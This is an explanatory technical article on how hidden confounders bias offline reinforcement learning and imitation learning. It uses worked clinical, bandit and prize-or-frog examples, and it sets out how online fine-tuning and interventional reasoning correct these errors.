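# Hidden confounders in offline reinforcement learning and what online fine-tuning corrects

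## Learning from records, hidden causes and learning by acting

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program on a fixed set of recorded decisions and their outcomes, without letting the program try decisions of its own. The records may be hospital charts, logs of human driving or transcripts of sales conversations. Other people or programs made the recorded decisions, often using information that was not recorded. For example, a physician may choose a stronger drug because a patient looks worse than the laboratory values suggest, but the chart includes only the values and the drug. Statisticians call an unrecorded influence on both a decision and its outcome a hidden confounder. A program that learns from confounded records can misestimate the effects of its own actions.

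Developers often follow offline training with online fine-tuning, in which the program acts in the real environment and learns from the results. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that part of the benefit of this fine-tuning comes from removing errors that hidden confounders cause.

### Decisions as a Markov decision process

Suppose a clinic treats a chronic disease and sees each patient once a month. The *state* s describes the patient's test results, symptoms and current medication at a visit. The *action* a is the treatment, say standard or intensive. The *reward* r is a number that scores the outcome, for instance 1 for a month without a relapse and 0 otherwise. By the next visit the patient is in a new state, s′. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability of choosing treatment a for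 a patient in state s.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the standard tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), defines a *Markov decision process* (MDP) as a set of states and actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the past matters only through the present state. Given today's state and treatment, the patient's earlier history makes no difference to what happens next.

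The aim is a policy with the highest expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . Many methods pursue it through a *value function*. The value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, and it obeys a recursion known as the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is drawn from the transition probabilities and a′ from the policy. The value of intensive treatment today is this month's expected result plus the discounted value of the patient's resulting state. Q-learning, a widely used method, replaces a′ with the best available action and adjusts its estimates until the two sides of the equation roughly agree. The finished policy picks the action with the highest estimated value. Because each value depends on later ones, an error in the estimate for one visit spreads to earlier visits.

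### Offline training, online training and the two in sequence

In online reinforcement learning, the current policy acts, the results are used to update it, and the updated policy acts again. Off-policy methods can also reuse experience from other policies, though they usually keep collecting more. Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset that a *behaviour policy*, possibly unknown, has already produced. The learned policy acts in the environment only after training has finished.

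One reason to work this way is cost. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that an interactive learner has to gather data again every time its policy changes, which is prohibitively expensive in the real world. There is a stronger reason in medicine, where Levine and colleagues remark that clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and that deploying a partially trained one "would be out of the question".

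The two-stage recipe is a compromise in which a program learns as much as possible from the records, then corrects the result with a limited amount of real interaction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes offline-to-online fine-tuning in its chapter on offline methods. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) study a version that allows for confounded records, which they call causal offline-to-online learning. In the clinic, the recipe would mean training the program on ten years of charts, then letting it choose treatments for some patients and training it further on how they fare.

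### The hidden cause

Offline learning assumes that the recorded action depends only on the recorded state and chance. This assumption is easy to overlook because it is implicit in the notation, such as Levine and colleagues' π_β(a | s) for the behaviour policy. Simulated environments can satisfy it by design. Those in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, are all fully observable, so a behaviour policy can use little information that the records lack. A physician, however, may act on something noticed in the examination room that was never recorded.

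Write u for what the physician noticed and did not write down. The causal graph for one visit then has these arrows, besides those from the recorded state s:

- u → a: patients who look worse are more likely to get the intensive treatment.
- u → r and u → s′: patients who look worse do worse, whichever treatment they get.
- a → r and a → s′: the treatment has its own effect, which is what the learner is after.

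Treatment and outcome are associated in the records because the treatment affects the outcome and because the patient's condition influences both. The records do not separate these two sources. The condition biases the estimated treatment effect only because it influences both treatment and outcome. A physician's preference for one drug, if unrelated to the patient, influences only the treatment and causes no such bias, while chance events after the visit influence only the outcome and add noise.

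*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes the sequential version, the *confounded Markov decision process*. At each step, the environment draws a value of u, the behaviour policy computes its action a from the state s and u, and the reward r and next state s′ depend on s, a and u. The learner receives s, a, r and s′ but never u. Diagrams in this literature usually leave u out and draw a two-headed arrow between the variables it affects.

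The hidden variable can be part of the environment's state. In an example from Li and colleagues, a skilled demonstrator playing the video game Pong sees the whole screen, while the learner sees it with the opponent masked. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better to the learner than they are. In a clinical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the hidden variable is the patient's age, which the physician uses but the learner can't see because of privacy rules.

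It can also be private information of the decision maker. Douglas and colleagues describe a stock trader who buys and sells on intuition or a non-public data source. The two cases are not sharply separate, since a trader's private knowledge confounds the data only if it bears on where the price is going. The graph is the same wherever u resides. Confounding depends on the difference between what the decision maker used and what the learner can see, so the same charts would be unconfounded for a learner with access to everything the physicians used.

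The formal definition draws a new value of u at every step, which makes u a *memoryless confounder*. This fits the examples poorly, because a Pong opponent stays near where it was a moment ago and a frail patient is usually still frail next month. The simplification makes the mathematics tractable but limits what the proofs cover.

### Conditioning and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observed treatments from imposed ones. P(r | s, a) describes outcomes among patients in state s who *were observed to receive* treatment a. P(r | s, do(a)) describes outcomes if someone *imposes* treatment a on patients in state s, regardless of what their physicians would have chosen. To compute the second, one replaces the mechanism that set the action with the imposed action and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. On the graph, this erases the arrows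 into a, including the one from u.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, set the two expected rewards side by side:

E[r | s, a] = Σᵤ E[r | s, a, u] · P(u | s, a)

E[r | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[r | s, a, u] · P(u | s)

The two lines differ only in their weights. The first averages over the hidden condition u using its distribution among patients who got treatment a, who are a sicker group when a is the intensive treatment. The second uses its distribution among all patients in state s. The two lines agree if, within a state, the choice of treatment is independent of u, or if u does not affect the outcome. Otherwise they can differ enough to make a beneficial treatment look harmful.

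A deployed policy intervenes: it prescribes the intensive treatment on the basis of the chart alone, so its choice carries no information about how the patient looks. The learner therefore needs to know the outcome when the treatment is assigned this way, but the records give the outcome among patients who happened to receive it. Ordinary offline methods assume that there are no unmeasured confounders, in which case the two are equal. Bareinboim and colleagues classify off-policy learning as "seeing" plus this assumption, and online learning as "doing", which does not need it.

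In general, the records alone cannot reveal that the assumption fails. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any environment fitting an MDP graph with a hidden common cause, another environment fits the same graph and produces the same recorded transition probabilities and average rewards, but responds differently to interventions. Testing for the Markov property does not help, because it can hold both in the confounded records and under intervention. They conclude that the standard MDP assumptions do not determine which policy is best, "however many samples are provided".

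Douglas and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict an expert's actions can predict its training data perfectly and still make mistakes once it acts, partly because it then treats its own actions as evidence about facts that only the expert knew. Training a larger model on more of the same data would not fix this.

### Coverage, distribution shift and partial observability

Offline learning has other well-known problems that writers often confuse with confounding. One is poor *coverage*. If no physician in the charts ever stopped a certain drug abruptly, the charts alone cannot show what happens to a patient who stops it that way. Levine and colleagues treat this as a problem no offline algorithm can solve, and assume that the dataset covers the rewarding parts of the environment. Confounding can occur without any such gap. Even if the charts contain thousands of patients in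 every state on each treatment, a hidden confounder will still skew the comparison between treatments.

*Distribution shift* arises when the learned policy leads patients into states that are rare in the records, where its estimates are unreliable. The tutorial illustrates this with a result about imitation. Suppose a learner has the correct action for every recorded state and makes errors at a rate ε on states like those in the data. Over H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the learner can instead visit the states that its own policy reaches and obtain correct actions there, the bound grows with Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, those terms are 100 and 1. The errors in this example accumulate without any hidden cause, since every label is correct.

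Confounding distorts estimates even in the states that appear most often in the records. A common defence against distribution shift is to keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, but this does not correct confounded estimates for treatments that physicians prescribed every day.

*Partial observability* is harder to tell apart from confounding because it also involves something hidden. In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation that depends on the true state. If the clinic's physicians worked remotely and decided from the same chart that the program will read, the patient's true condition would be hidden from both. It would still affect the outcome, but it could influence the treatment only through the chart. Among patients with identical charts, the choice of treatment would carry no information about the condition. As da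 Costa Cunha and colleagues note, conditioning and intervening give the same answer in a POMDP without confounding. The learner has to cope with uncertainty, but the records are not misleading about the effects of treatment.

This holds only if the learner uses everything the physicians used. If the physicians also read the pages from earlier visits and the program reads only the latest page, the earlier pages become a hidden confounder, even though they are in the archive.

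*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes causal confusion, an error in which the imitator relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them. Unlike a hidden confounder, the misleading variable is fully observed, and the imitator's reliance on it explains why "access to more information can yield worse performance."

### What acting might correct, and its price

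Online fine-tuning can address several of these problems at once. The program can try treatments missing from the records, and it trains on the states its own policy reaches. Its choices also do not depend on what a physician noticed but did not record. An improvement after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about which error has shrunk, and attributing it to the removal of confounding requires ruling out the other explanations.

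Online fine-tuning also carries risks, which in a clinic fall on the patients whom a half-trained program treats. Offline learning is most appealing where experiments are dangerous or expensive, but in some of these settings, such as hospitals, experts also act on information they never record. It therefore matters which errors learned from records online fine-tuning can correct, and how much real-world trial, with its expense and risk of harm, this takes.

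## How an unrecorded variable biases values learned from logged data

Offline methods usually estimate values by regression. The program adjusts its estimate for an action until the average squared difference from the recorded outcomes is as small as possible, and the number that achieves this is the average outcome among the cases where someone took that action. Consider a single decision with action a, outcome y and hidden variable u, among cases that share the same recorded state. With enough records, regression arrives at P(y | a), which weights the values of u by P(u | a). A program that imposes the action on everyone will instead obtain P(y | do(a)), which weights them by P(u). The bias is the difference between the two:

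bias(a) = Σᵤ P(y | a, u) · [P(u | a) − P(u)]

Bayes' rule gives P(u | a) = P(u) · P(a | u) / P(a). Substituting this shows that the bias equals the covariance between P(y | a, u) and P(a | u) as u varies, divided by P(a). The bias is negative, and the action looks worse than it is, if decision makers favour it in cases that tend to turn out badly. The bias is positive, and the action looks better than it is, if they save it for favourable cases, as the Pong player does with shots to the centre. The bias does not depend on the number of records, so logging more of the same data would not reduce it.

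### The treatment example

Suppose half the patients with a given chart are severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors can tell which is which but do not write it down. A drug raises the chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.4 in severe cases and from 0.8 to 0.9 in mild ones, so it helps everybody. The doctors give it to 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. Among 1,000 patients, the expected counts are:

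| | Given the drug | Of these, recovered | Not given the drug | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 180 | 50 | 10 |
| Mild | 50 | 45 | 450 | 360 |
| All | 500 | 225 | 500 | 370 |

Because the charts omit severity, a program can reconstruct only the bottom row. It finds a recovery rate of 225/500 = 0.45 with the drug and 370/500 = 0.74 without it, and the drug appears to cost 29 percentage points. If someone imposed each treatment on all the patients, the rates would be

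- with the drug: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65
- without it: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50

The drug actually adds 15 points, and the records reverse the ranking. Statisticians know this kind of reversal as Simpson's paradox.

The bias formula accounts for the whole discrepancy. Severe patients make up 90% of those on the drug instead of 50%, and their recovery rate on the drug is 0.5 lower than that of mild patients, so the bias is 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.20. Among untreated patients, they make up 10% instead of 50%, and their recovery rate is 0.6 lower, so the bias is (−0.4) × (−0.6) = +0.24.

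A program that acts on these estimates will never prescribe the drug. The estimates predict that 74% of patients will recover without it, but only 50% will. That is lower than the 59.5% recovery rate of the doctors whose records the program learned from, and treating everyone would have raised the rate to 65%.

Collecting more charts narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value without correcting the bias. The 95% confidence interval for the drug's apparent effect runs from about −0.47 to −0.11 with 100 patients and from −0.31 to −0.27 with 10,000. Both intervals exclude the true effect, +0.15.

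Much weaker confounding would still lead the program to the wrong conclusion. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) measures the strength of confounding by Γ, the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same action under two values of the hidden variable. In the treatment example, Γ is 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the doctors instead gave the drug to about 64% of severe patients and 36% of mild ones, Γ would be 1.75 and the two recorded recovery rates would be equal. Any stronger preference of this kind would make the drug look harmful.

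### How the error travels through an episode

In a longer episode, each Bellman update, or backup, combines an expected reward with the value of the states that may follow. Q-learning on confounded records takes both ingredients from what happened when someone chose the action:

Q̂(s, a) = E[r | s, a] + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′)

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues write the correct recursion with do(a) in place of a. A hidden cause can therefore bias the reward, the next-state distribution or both, and the next-state value on the right-hand side may already contain errors from later steps.

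Confounding at one visit can cause a mistake at an earlier one. Suppose that at the first visit a program either leaves a patient with a family doctor, where the recovery rate is 0.70, or refers the patient to the hospital in the treatment example. No hidden variable affects this choice. Referral has no reward of its own and there is no discounting, so its value is that of the best treatment at the hospital. The true value is 0.65, which makes the family doctor the better choice, but the program computes 0.74 from the records and refers the patient. At the hospital it then withholds the drug, leaving the patient with a 0.50 chance of recovery.

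In the next example, both parts of the backup are biased. Patients who do not recover return once for another round of treatment. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that half of those who return are severe cases, although the real share would be higher. The value of an action at the first visit is its chance of success plus its chance of failure times the value of the second visit.

| Action at the first visit | True value | Value learned from records |
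|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.88 | 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.74 = 0.86 |
| No drug | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.65 = 0.83 | 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.93 |

The program withholds the drug twice and predicts that 93% of patients will recover, but only 75% do. About 84% would have recovered under the doctors' own habits. The learned value of the drug is almost correct only because the program underrates the drug's immediate effect and overrates the second visit, and these errors nearly cancel. In longer episodes, errors can also add up. If the reward estimated from the records is too high by the same amount b at every step of an endless process, the estimated value is too high by b/(1 − γ), which is ten times b when γ is 0.9.

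Biased transitions can mislead a learner even when the reward is clear. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) describes a simulated corridor beside a pool of lava. A short route to the goal passes the lava, and a longer route is safe. An expert who can feel the wind moves forward on the short route when the wind is favourable and pauses otherwise. The learner cannot detect the wind, and no forward move in the recorded transitions ends in lava. A policy that moves forward in any wind will sometimes end there. The team trained a standard method that learns values by distinguishing states that follow an action from unrelated states. It overvalued forward moves, and its success rate stayed below the expert's 100%.

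The bias also affects methods that learn a model of the environment and plan inside it. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, give the transition model that can be learned from logs that omit the hidden variable u. This model weights each value of u by P(u | s, a), as regression does, so simulated episodes reproduce the bias.

### Why caution about rare actions does not help

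Offline algorithms already include a good deal of caution, mostly directed at poor coverage. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used example, adds a penalty to the training objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives its central term as

E[Q(s, a)] for a drawn from μ − E[Q(s, a)] for a drawn from the data

where μ is a distribution over actions, typically one that favours those with high estimated values. Minimising the term lowers the values of actions that μ selects more often than the behaviour policy did, and raises the values of actions common in the data. As *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, CQL reduces the values of out-of-distribution actions. This is a sensible precaution where a program might otherwise assign a high value to something nobody has tried.

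In the treatment example, however, half the patients received the drug and half did not. If μ gives the two actions equal weight, the penalty is zero. If μ puts all its weight on the action that currently has the higher estimate, the penalty lowers the estimate for withholding the drug and raises the estimate for giving it. A heavy penalty can make the two estimates equal, but it cannot put the drug ahead, because the penalty falls to zero once they are equal.

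Other pessimistic methods replace each estimate with the lower end of a confidence interval. With 10,000 patients, those lower ends are about 0.44 for the drug and 0.73 for no drug, so the ranking remains wrong. In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) treat limited coverage and unmeasured confounding as separate problems. They deal with the confounding first, then use pessimism for the remaining statistical uncertainty. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022) also builds its pessimistic estimates from quantities that correct for the hidden variable.

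Pace and colleagues explain the difference by dividing the uncertainty in an estimated value into three parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data. Their new term, *delphic* uncertainty, refers to disagreement among models that reproduce the records equally well but imply different values for a new policy. In one such model of the treatment example, severity plays no role, doctors prescribe at random and the drug really does reduce recovery from 0.74 to 0.45. This model would produce the same records but reverse which treatment is best. Unlimited data would remove the epistemic part of the uncertainty but not the delphic part. In a simulation of sepsis care where doctors knew whether a patient was diabetic but the dataset omitted it, Pace and colleagues found that their measure of delphic uncertainty rose with the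 strength of confounding and did not fall as they added data.

A program could also be pessimistic about hidden causes, but it would need bounds on how well each treatment might work, which confidence intervals for the recorded averages do not provide.

### Standard algorithms on confounded data

Zhu, Yu and Zhang (2022) ran an early test of this problem in deep reinforcement learning in *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data*. Noting a lack of benchmark tasks, they adapted Pendulum, a standard exercise in which a controller swings a weighted arm upright. In their version, EmotionalPendulum, a simulated person rides at the end of the arm and chooses the force. The rider sometimes becomes frightened at high speed and slows down, or bored at low speed and speeds up, whether or not this helps. The environment gives a bonus reward as encouragement when the rider is visibly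 upset. The bonus depends on the emotion, not the action, but the dataset omits emotions, so irrational actions seem to cause it.

The team varied four settings to make 16 versions of the task: how often the controls failed, how often the rider was upset, the speed that separated fear from boredom, and the probability (70% or 90%) that an upset rider acted irrationally. They trained CQL on the recordings and compared it with behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions, and with two corrected forms of CQL.

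The corrections use a special feature of the task. The controls sometimes fail and execute a random force, and the dataset contains both the intended and the executed force. The intention affects the result only through the force that the machine executes. Zhu and colleagues use this fact to estimate how likely each recorded result would be if someone had imposed the action, relative to its likelihood in the data. One form of CQL weights each record by this ratio, and the other samples records in proportion to it. Averaging the published scores over the eight settings at each level of irrationality gives the following, where higher is better:

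| Method | 70% irrational when upset | 90% irrational when upset |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | −704 | −1,024 |
| CQL | 0 | −260 |
| CQL, reweighted | 132 | 76 |
| CQL, resampled | 139 | 97 |

More irrational behaviour also makes the recordings worse as demonstrations, and the corrected methods score lower too. But the gap between ordinary and reweighted CQL grows from about 130 points to about 340, as expected if confounding caused much of the damage. The comparison is informative because both versions learn from the same recordings with the same basic algorithm. The correction made little difference when the rider was seldom upset and usually rational. In one such setting, ordinary CQL scored 119.2 and the resampled version 117.1, a small exception to the paper's claim that both corrections did better in every setting. Zhu and colleagues also tested a windy variant in which the hidden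 variable affected the next state as well as the reward, and the corrected algorithms did better there too. The corrections require knowing the causal graph, which the team had designed themselves.

Pace and colleagues ran a more realistic test using records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays. They removed up to 14 variables, including age, weight and diagnoses, and trained policies for giving fluids and drugs that support blood pressure. They scored the policies with a statistical estimate that included the removed variables. CQL scored 68.2 with nothing removed and 59.3 with all 14 variables removed. Behaviour cloning fell from 65.4 to 59.6, so CQL's advantage disappeared. Removing variables also takes away information that any policy could use, which probably explains part of both declines. No patient was treated with these policies, and the estimate cannot correct for anything the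 doctors knew that was missing from the original records.

Newer benchmarks are larger, but they do not always isolate confounding as well as the pendulum does. Li and colleagues extended their masked version of Pong to twelve Atari games. They trained DQN, the neural-network form of Q-learning, on one million steps of the demonstrator's play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, DQN averaged 0.10. A DQN that learned from its own play on the masked screen averaged only 0.13 in the same number of steps and typically began to improve after three million, so the tasks were hard for DQN even without confounded data. Plain DQN also lacks CQL's protection against overvaluing untried actions, which may have contributed to its low score on the recorded data. A modified DQN that uses worst-case assumptions about hidden causes averaged 1.04 on the same data, so the recordings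 contained enough information to play well.

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested CQL on 18 tasks with simulated robots. The offline data came from agents with full sensor readings, but CQL learned from it with one or more readings removed. An online learner then received extra reward for moving towards states that CQL valued highly. This form of guidance leaves the best policy unchanged but can speed up or slow down the search for it. The guided learner averaged 85% of the score of the same learner without guidance, and did worse in 12 of the 18 tasks. In one version of Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, its best return was 1,038, against 3,321 without guidance. The main results include no matching run on unconfounded data, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from confounding and how much from using CQL's values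 as a guide.

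## How an agent mistakes its own actions for the expert's

The values learned in the treatment example were already wrong when training ended. An imitation learner, which predicts what an expert would do next and then does it, can also go wrong later, while it is acting. It bases each prediction on the history so far, which soon includes its own actions. In the training records, every earlier action came from an expert who may have known something the records omit, so each action could be a clue to that hidden fact. A learner trained only on expert histories treats its own actions as the same kind of clue, even though they add no information about the hidden fact beyond what it already had.

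Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of a self-driving car trained on people who slow down when the weather forecast warns of ice. The car does not receive the forecast, so once it is driving fast, it could infer from its own speed that the road has no ice. Researchers call this error *self-delusion* or *auto-suggestive delusion*.

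### The prize-or-frog problem

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a game with two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. The records list which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

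A model fitted to these records predicts the expert's games as well as anyone could without knowing the arrangement. Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. After the expert opens a box, the model predicts a prize with probability 1 and is always right.

Now suppose the model plays the game itself. It has no information about the boxes, so it picks one at random, using the probabilities it has learned. It then predicts a prize with probability 1, whichever box it picked. The true probability is 1/2. Writing θ for the hidden arrangement, a for the choice and o for what is in the box, the two calculations are

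P(o = prize | a) = Σ_θ P(o = prize | θ, a) · P(θ | a) = 1

P(o = prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(o = prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = 1/2

The weights differ as in the treatment example. In the records, the expert opened box 1 only when it held the prize, so P(θ | a) puts all its weight on that arrangement. When the model opens box 1 at random, the chance that it holds the prize is still 50%.

We cannot tell from the data which formula is right, as with confounded records in general. If a host always put the prize in the box the player had just chosen, the records would look the same, but the prediction of 1 would also be correct for the model's own choices. Ortega and colleagues make this point by reversing the causal arrow between the arrangement and the choice.

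Douglas and colleagues measure the potential for delusion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, from the model's action probabilities p(a) to those of an expert who sees the hidden state s:

λ = D_KL( p(a | s) ‖ p(a) )

In the prize-or-frog problem, λ is log 2, or one bit, which is all the information there is about the boxes. λ would be zero if the expert ignored the hidden state. It does not account for what the agent observes after acting, which may or may not correct the error.

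### How the error reaches the next decision

In a longer task, the agent uses its estimate of the hidden variable to choose its next action. Ortega and colleagues compare two ways of updating that estimate after an action a and an observation o:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would have taken this action if θ were true, so it belongs in the calculation when the expert acted. If the agent acted without knowing θ, the factor must be left out because the action is not evidence about θ. The agent can still learn from what happened after the action.

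In the prize-or-frog problem, the extra factor in the first formula prevents the agent from inferring where the prize is after it finds a frog. The formula gives both arrangements a probability of zero. If the prize were in the other box, the expert would not have opened this one, and if the prize were in this box, the agent would not have found a frog. The second formula correctly places the prize in the other box.

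The treatment example shows the same error with less extreme numbers. Suppose a program imitates the doctors, and a patient's severity stays the same from one visit to the next. At the first visit, the program happens to withhold the drug, and the patient does not recover. Failure to recover is four times as likely in a severe case as in a mild one (0.8 against 0.2), so the probability that the patient is severely ill should rise from 0.50 to 0.80. But the doctors withheld the drug from 90% of mild patients and only 10% of severe ones. If the program treats its own decision as a doctor's, it computes

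(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

and concludes that the patient is probably mildly ill. At the next visit, it prescribes the drug with probability 0.35, where the correct estimate of severity would have led it to do so with probability 0.74.

Ortega and colleagues note that engineers who design controllers in the usual way avoid this mistake without thinking about it. They treat the controller's actions as inputs from outside the probabilistic model, so the model never assigns those actions a probability. A sequence model trained on whole trajectories predicts each action and observation from everything before it, so it learns the formula with the extra factor.

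A related error affects offline methods that train a sequence model on trajectories labelled with their outcomes, then specify a good outcome and carry out the actions the model predicts. Ortega and colleagues argue that specifying the goal is itself an action, and that conditioning on it gives the model false information about the hidden variable. In the treatment example, 595 of the 1,000 patients recovered, of whom 405 were mildly ill and 225 had taken the drug. A program that specifies recovery will therefore treat the patient as mildly ill with probability 0.68. It will prescribe the drug with probability 0.38, compared with 0.50 if it had specified no outcome, even though the drug helps everyone.

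### A bandit with five arms

A *multi-armed bandit* is a row of slot machines, or arms, that pay out at different rates. Ortega and colleagues use one with five arms. One arm, chosen at random and then fixed, pays a reward with probability 0.75, and each of the others pays with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator has to work out which arm is best from the pulls and rewards it sees.

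Suppose the imitator pulls an arm at random and gets nothing. Its belief that this arm is the best one started at 0.20. The new belief depends on how it reads the pull:

| Reading of the pull | Weight for the pulled arm | Weight for the other four | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's choice | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 | 4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.06 | 0.33 |
| An intervention | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 4 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.60 | 0.08 |

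If the imitator treats its own pull as the expert's, a pull that earns no reward makes it more confident in that arm. The pull multiplies the odds of that arm against any other by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and the missing reward divides them by 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the odds double. Ten unrewarded pulls of the same arm would raise the imitator's belief in it to 0.996.

Ortega and colleagues ran three 20-round games under each reading, with arm 1 as the best arm. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it settled on arm 1 in all three games and chose it in 14 of the 15 pulls from their last five rounds. When it treated them as the expert's, it settled on arm 1 in one game, mostly on arm 2 in another and on arm 3 in the third.

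In the last of these games, the model pulled arm 3 nineteen times and got five rewards, about what a poor arm should yield. The rewards alone favour arm 1 over arm 3 by about 20,000 to 1. But the model treats the nineteen pulls as the expert's, which multiplies the odds in favour of arm 3 by 6¹⁹, bringing them to about 31 billion to 1.

The three printed games are only short illustrations, but they are more repetitive than the stated rule would normally produce. A model that copies the expert also copies the expert's lapses, so it should pull even an arm it is certain about only 60% of the time. Eighteen identical pulls in a row, as in the game with arm 3, would then happen about once in 10,000 attempts.

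Vuorio and colleagues offer better evidence from the same bandit. They trained a recurrent neural network, which has a memory of earlier steps, to imitate the expert over games of 100 rounds. They repeated the training ten times and generated new expert data for every update, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure. On the expert's games, the network's predictions closely matched the exact probabilities obtained by treating every pull as the expert's. Those probabilities are correct for predicting the expert, but the network kept following them when it played for itself and did much worse than the expert.

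### Latching and its threshold

Developers of self-driving cars had seen imitators repeat their own actions long before this analysis. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) cites reports of learners that repeated steering, braking or acceleration, and calls this *latching*. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022), an article for general readers, gives the example of a car that begins to turn and keeps turning, driving in circles.

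Swamy and colleagues trace latching to a wrong assumption about who chose the past actions. An off-policy imitator is trained only on situations the expert produced, so it in effect treats every past action as the expert's, including its own. The imitator's first action may have been a guess. But an expert who knows the hidden context tends to act consistently with it, so once the imitator treats the guess as the expert's action, repeating it looks like the best prediction.

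To study this, Swamy and colleagues generalised the bandit. It has K arms, and the expert pulls a wrong one with probability e, choosing evenly among the wrong arms. The feedback on each pull is wrong with probability d. Ortega and colleagues' version has K = 5, e = 0.4 and d = 0.25. Swamy and colleagues ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps for many combinations of e and d, and recorded whether the learner ended up making more mistakes than the expert. With off-policy learning, a small change in e or d could turn success into failure, a jump they called a *phase transition*.

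They found the transitions by simulation, but a short calculation with their model accounts for them. Suppose an off-policy learner keeps pulling a wrong arm. Each pull changes the log odds that this arm, and not the correct one, is best:

- **The pull.** The expert pulls an arm with probability 1 − e if it is best and e/(K − 1) if it is not. Reading the pull as the expert's therefore adds log[(1 − e)(K − 1)/e].
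- **The feedback.** The arm is wrong, so the feedback is negative with probability 1 − d, which subtracts log[(1 − d)/d]. With probability d it is positive by mistake, which adds the same amount.

On average, the pull outweighs the feedback, and the error becomes entrenched, when

log[(1 − e)(K − 1)/e] > (1 − d) log[(1 − d)/d] − d log[(1 − d)/d]

With Ortega and colleagues' numbers and natural logarithms, the left side is 1.79 and the right side is 0.55, so each pull of a wrong arm tends to strengthen the learner's belief in it. When the right side is larger, the belief weakens with each pull until the learner tries something else. These changes accumulate over thousands of pulls, so when the two sides are nearly equal, a slight change in e or d can reverse the final result. Chance still matters early on, because even when the left side is larger, the learner may start with the correct arm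 or find it before becoming confident in a wrong one.

The calculation leaves out one feature of the simulations. Swamy and colleagues also made their learners pull an arm other than the one chosen with probability e, so the learners kept sampling the correct arm now and then. Suppose a convinced learner pulls its favourite arm with probability 1 − e and each of the others with probability x = e/(K − 1). The left side of the condition then shrinks by a factor of (1 − e − x)/(1 − e + x). With five arms, errors become entrenched when the feedback noise exceeds the following levels:

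| Expert's error rate e | Threshold for d, repeated pulls only | Threshold for d, with occasional other pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

These thresholds apply to noise below 0.5. At 0.5, the feedback contains no information, so no method can succeed. Above 0.5, a learner that knows the noise rate can reverse the feedback, so the same thresholds apply to one minus the noise rate.

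As this calculation predicts, the plot published by Swamy and colleagues shows that off-policy learning changes abruptly from success to failure and tolerates a wider range of feedback noise as the expert makes more mistakes. In a setting where it fails, the learner picks an arm at random, repeats it indefinitely and is right about one time in five, even after 2,000 rounds of feedback. On-policy learning, which in this experiment means leaving out the factor for the learner's own pulls, matches the expert wherever the feedback contains any information.

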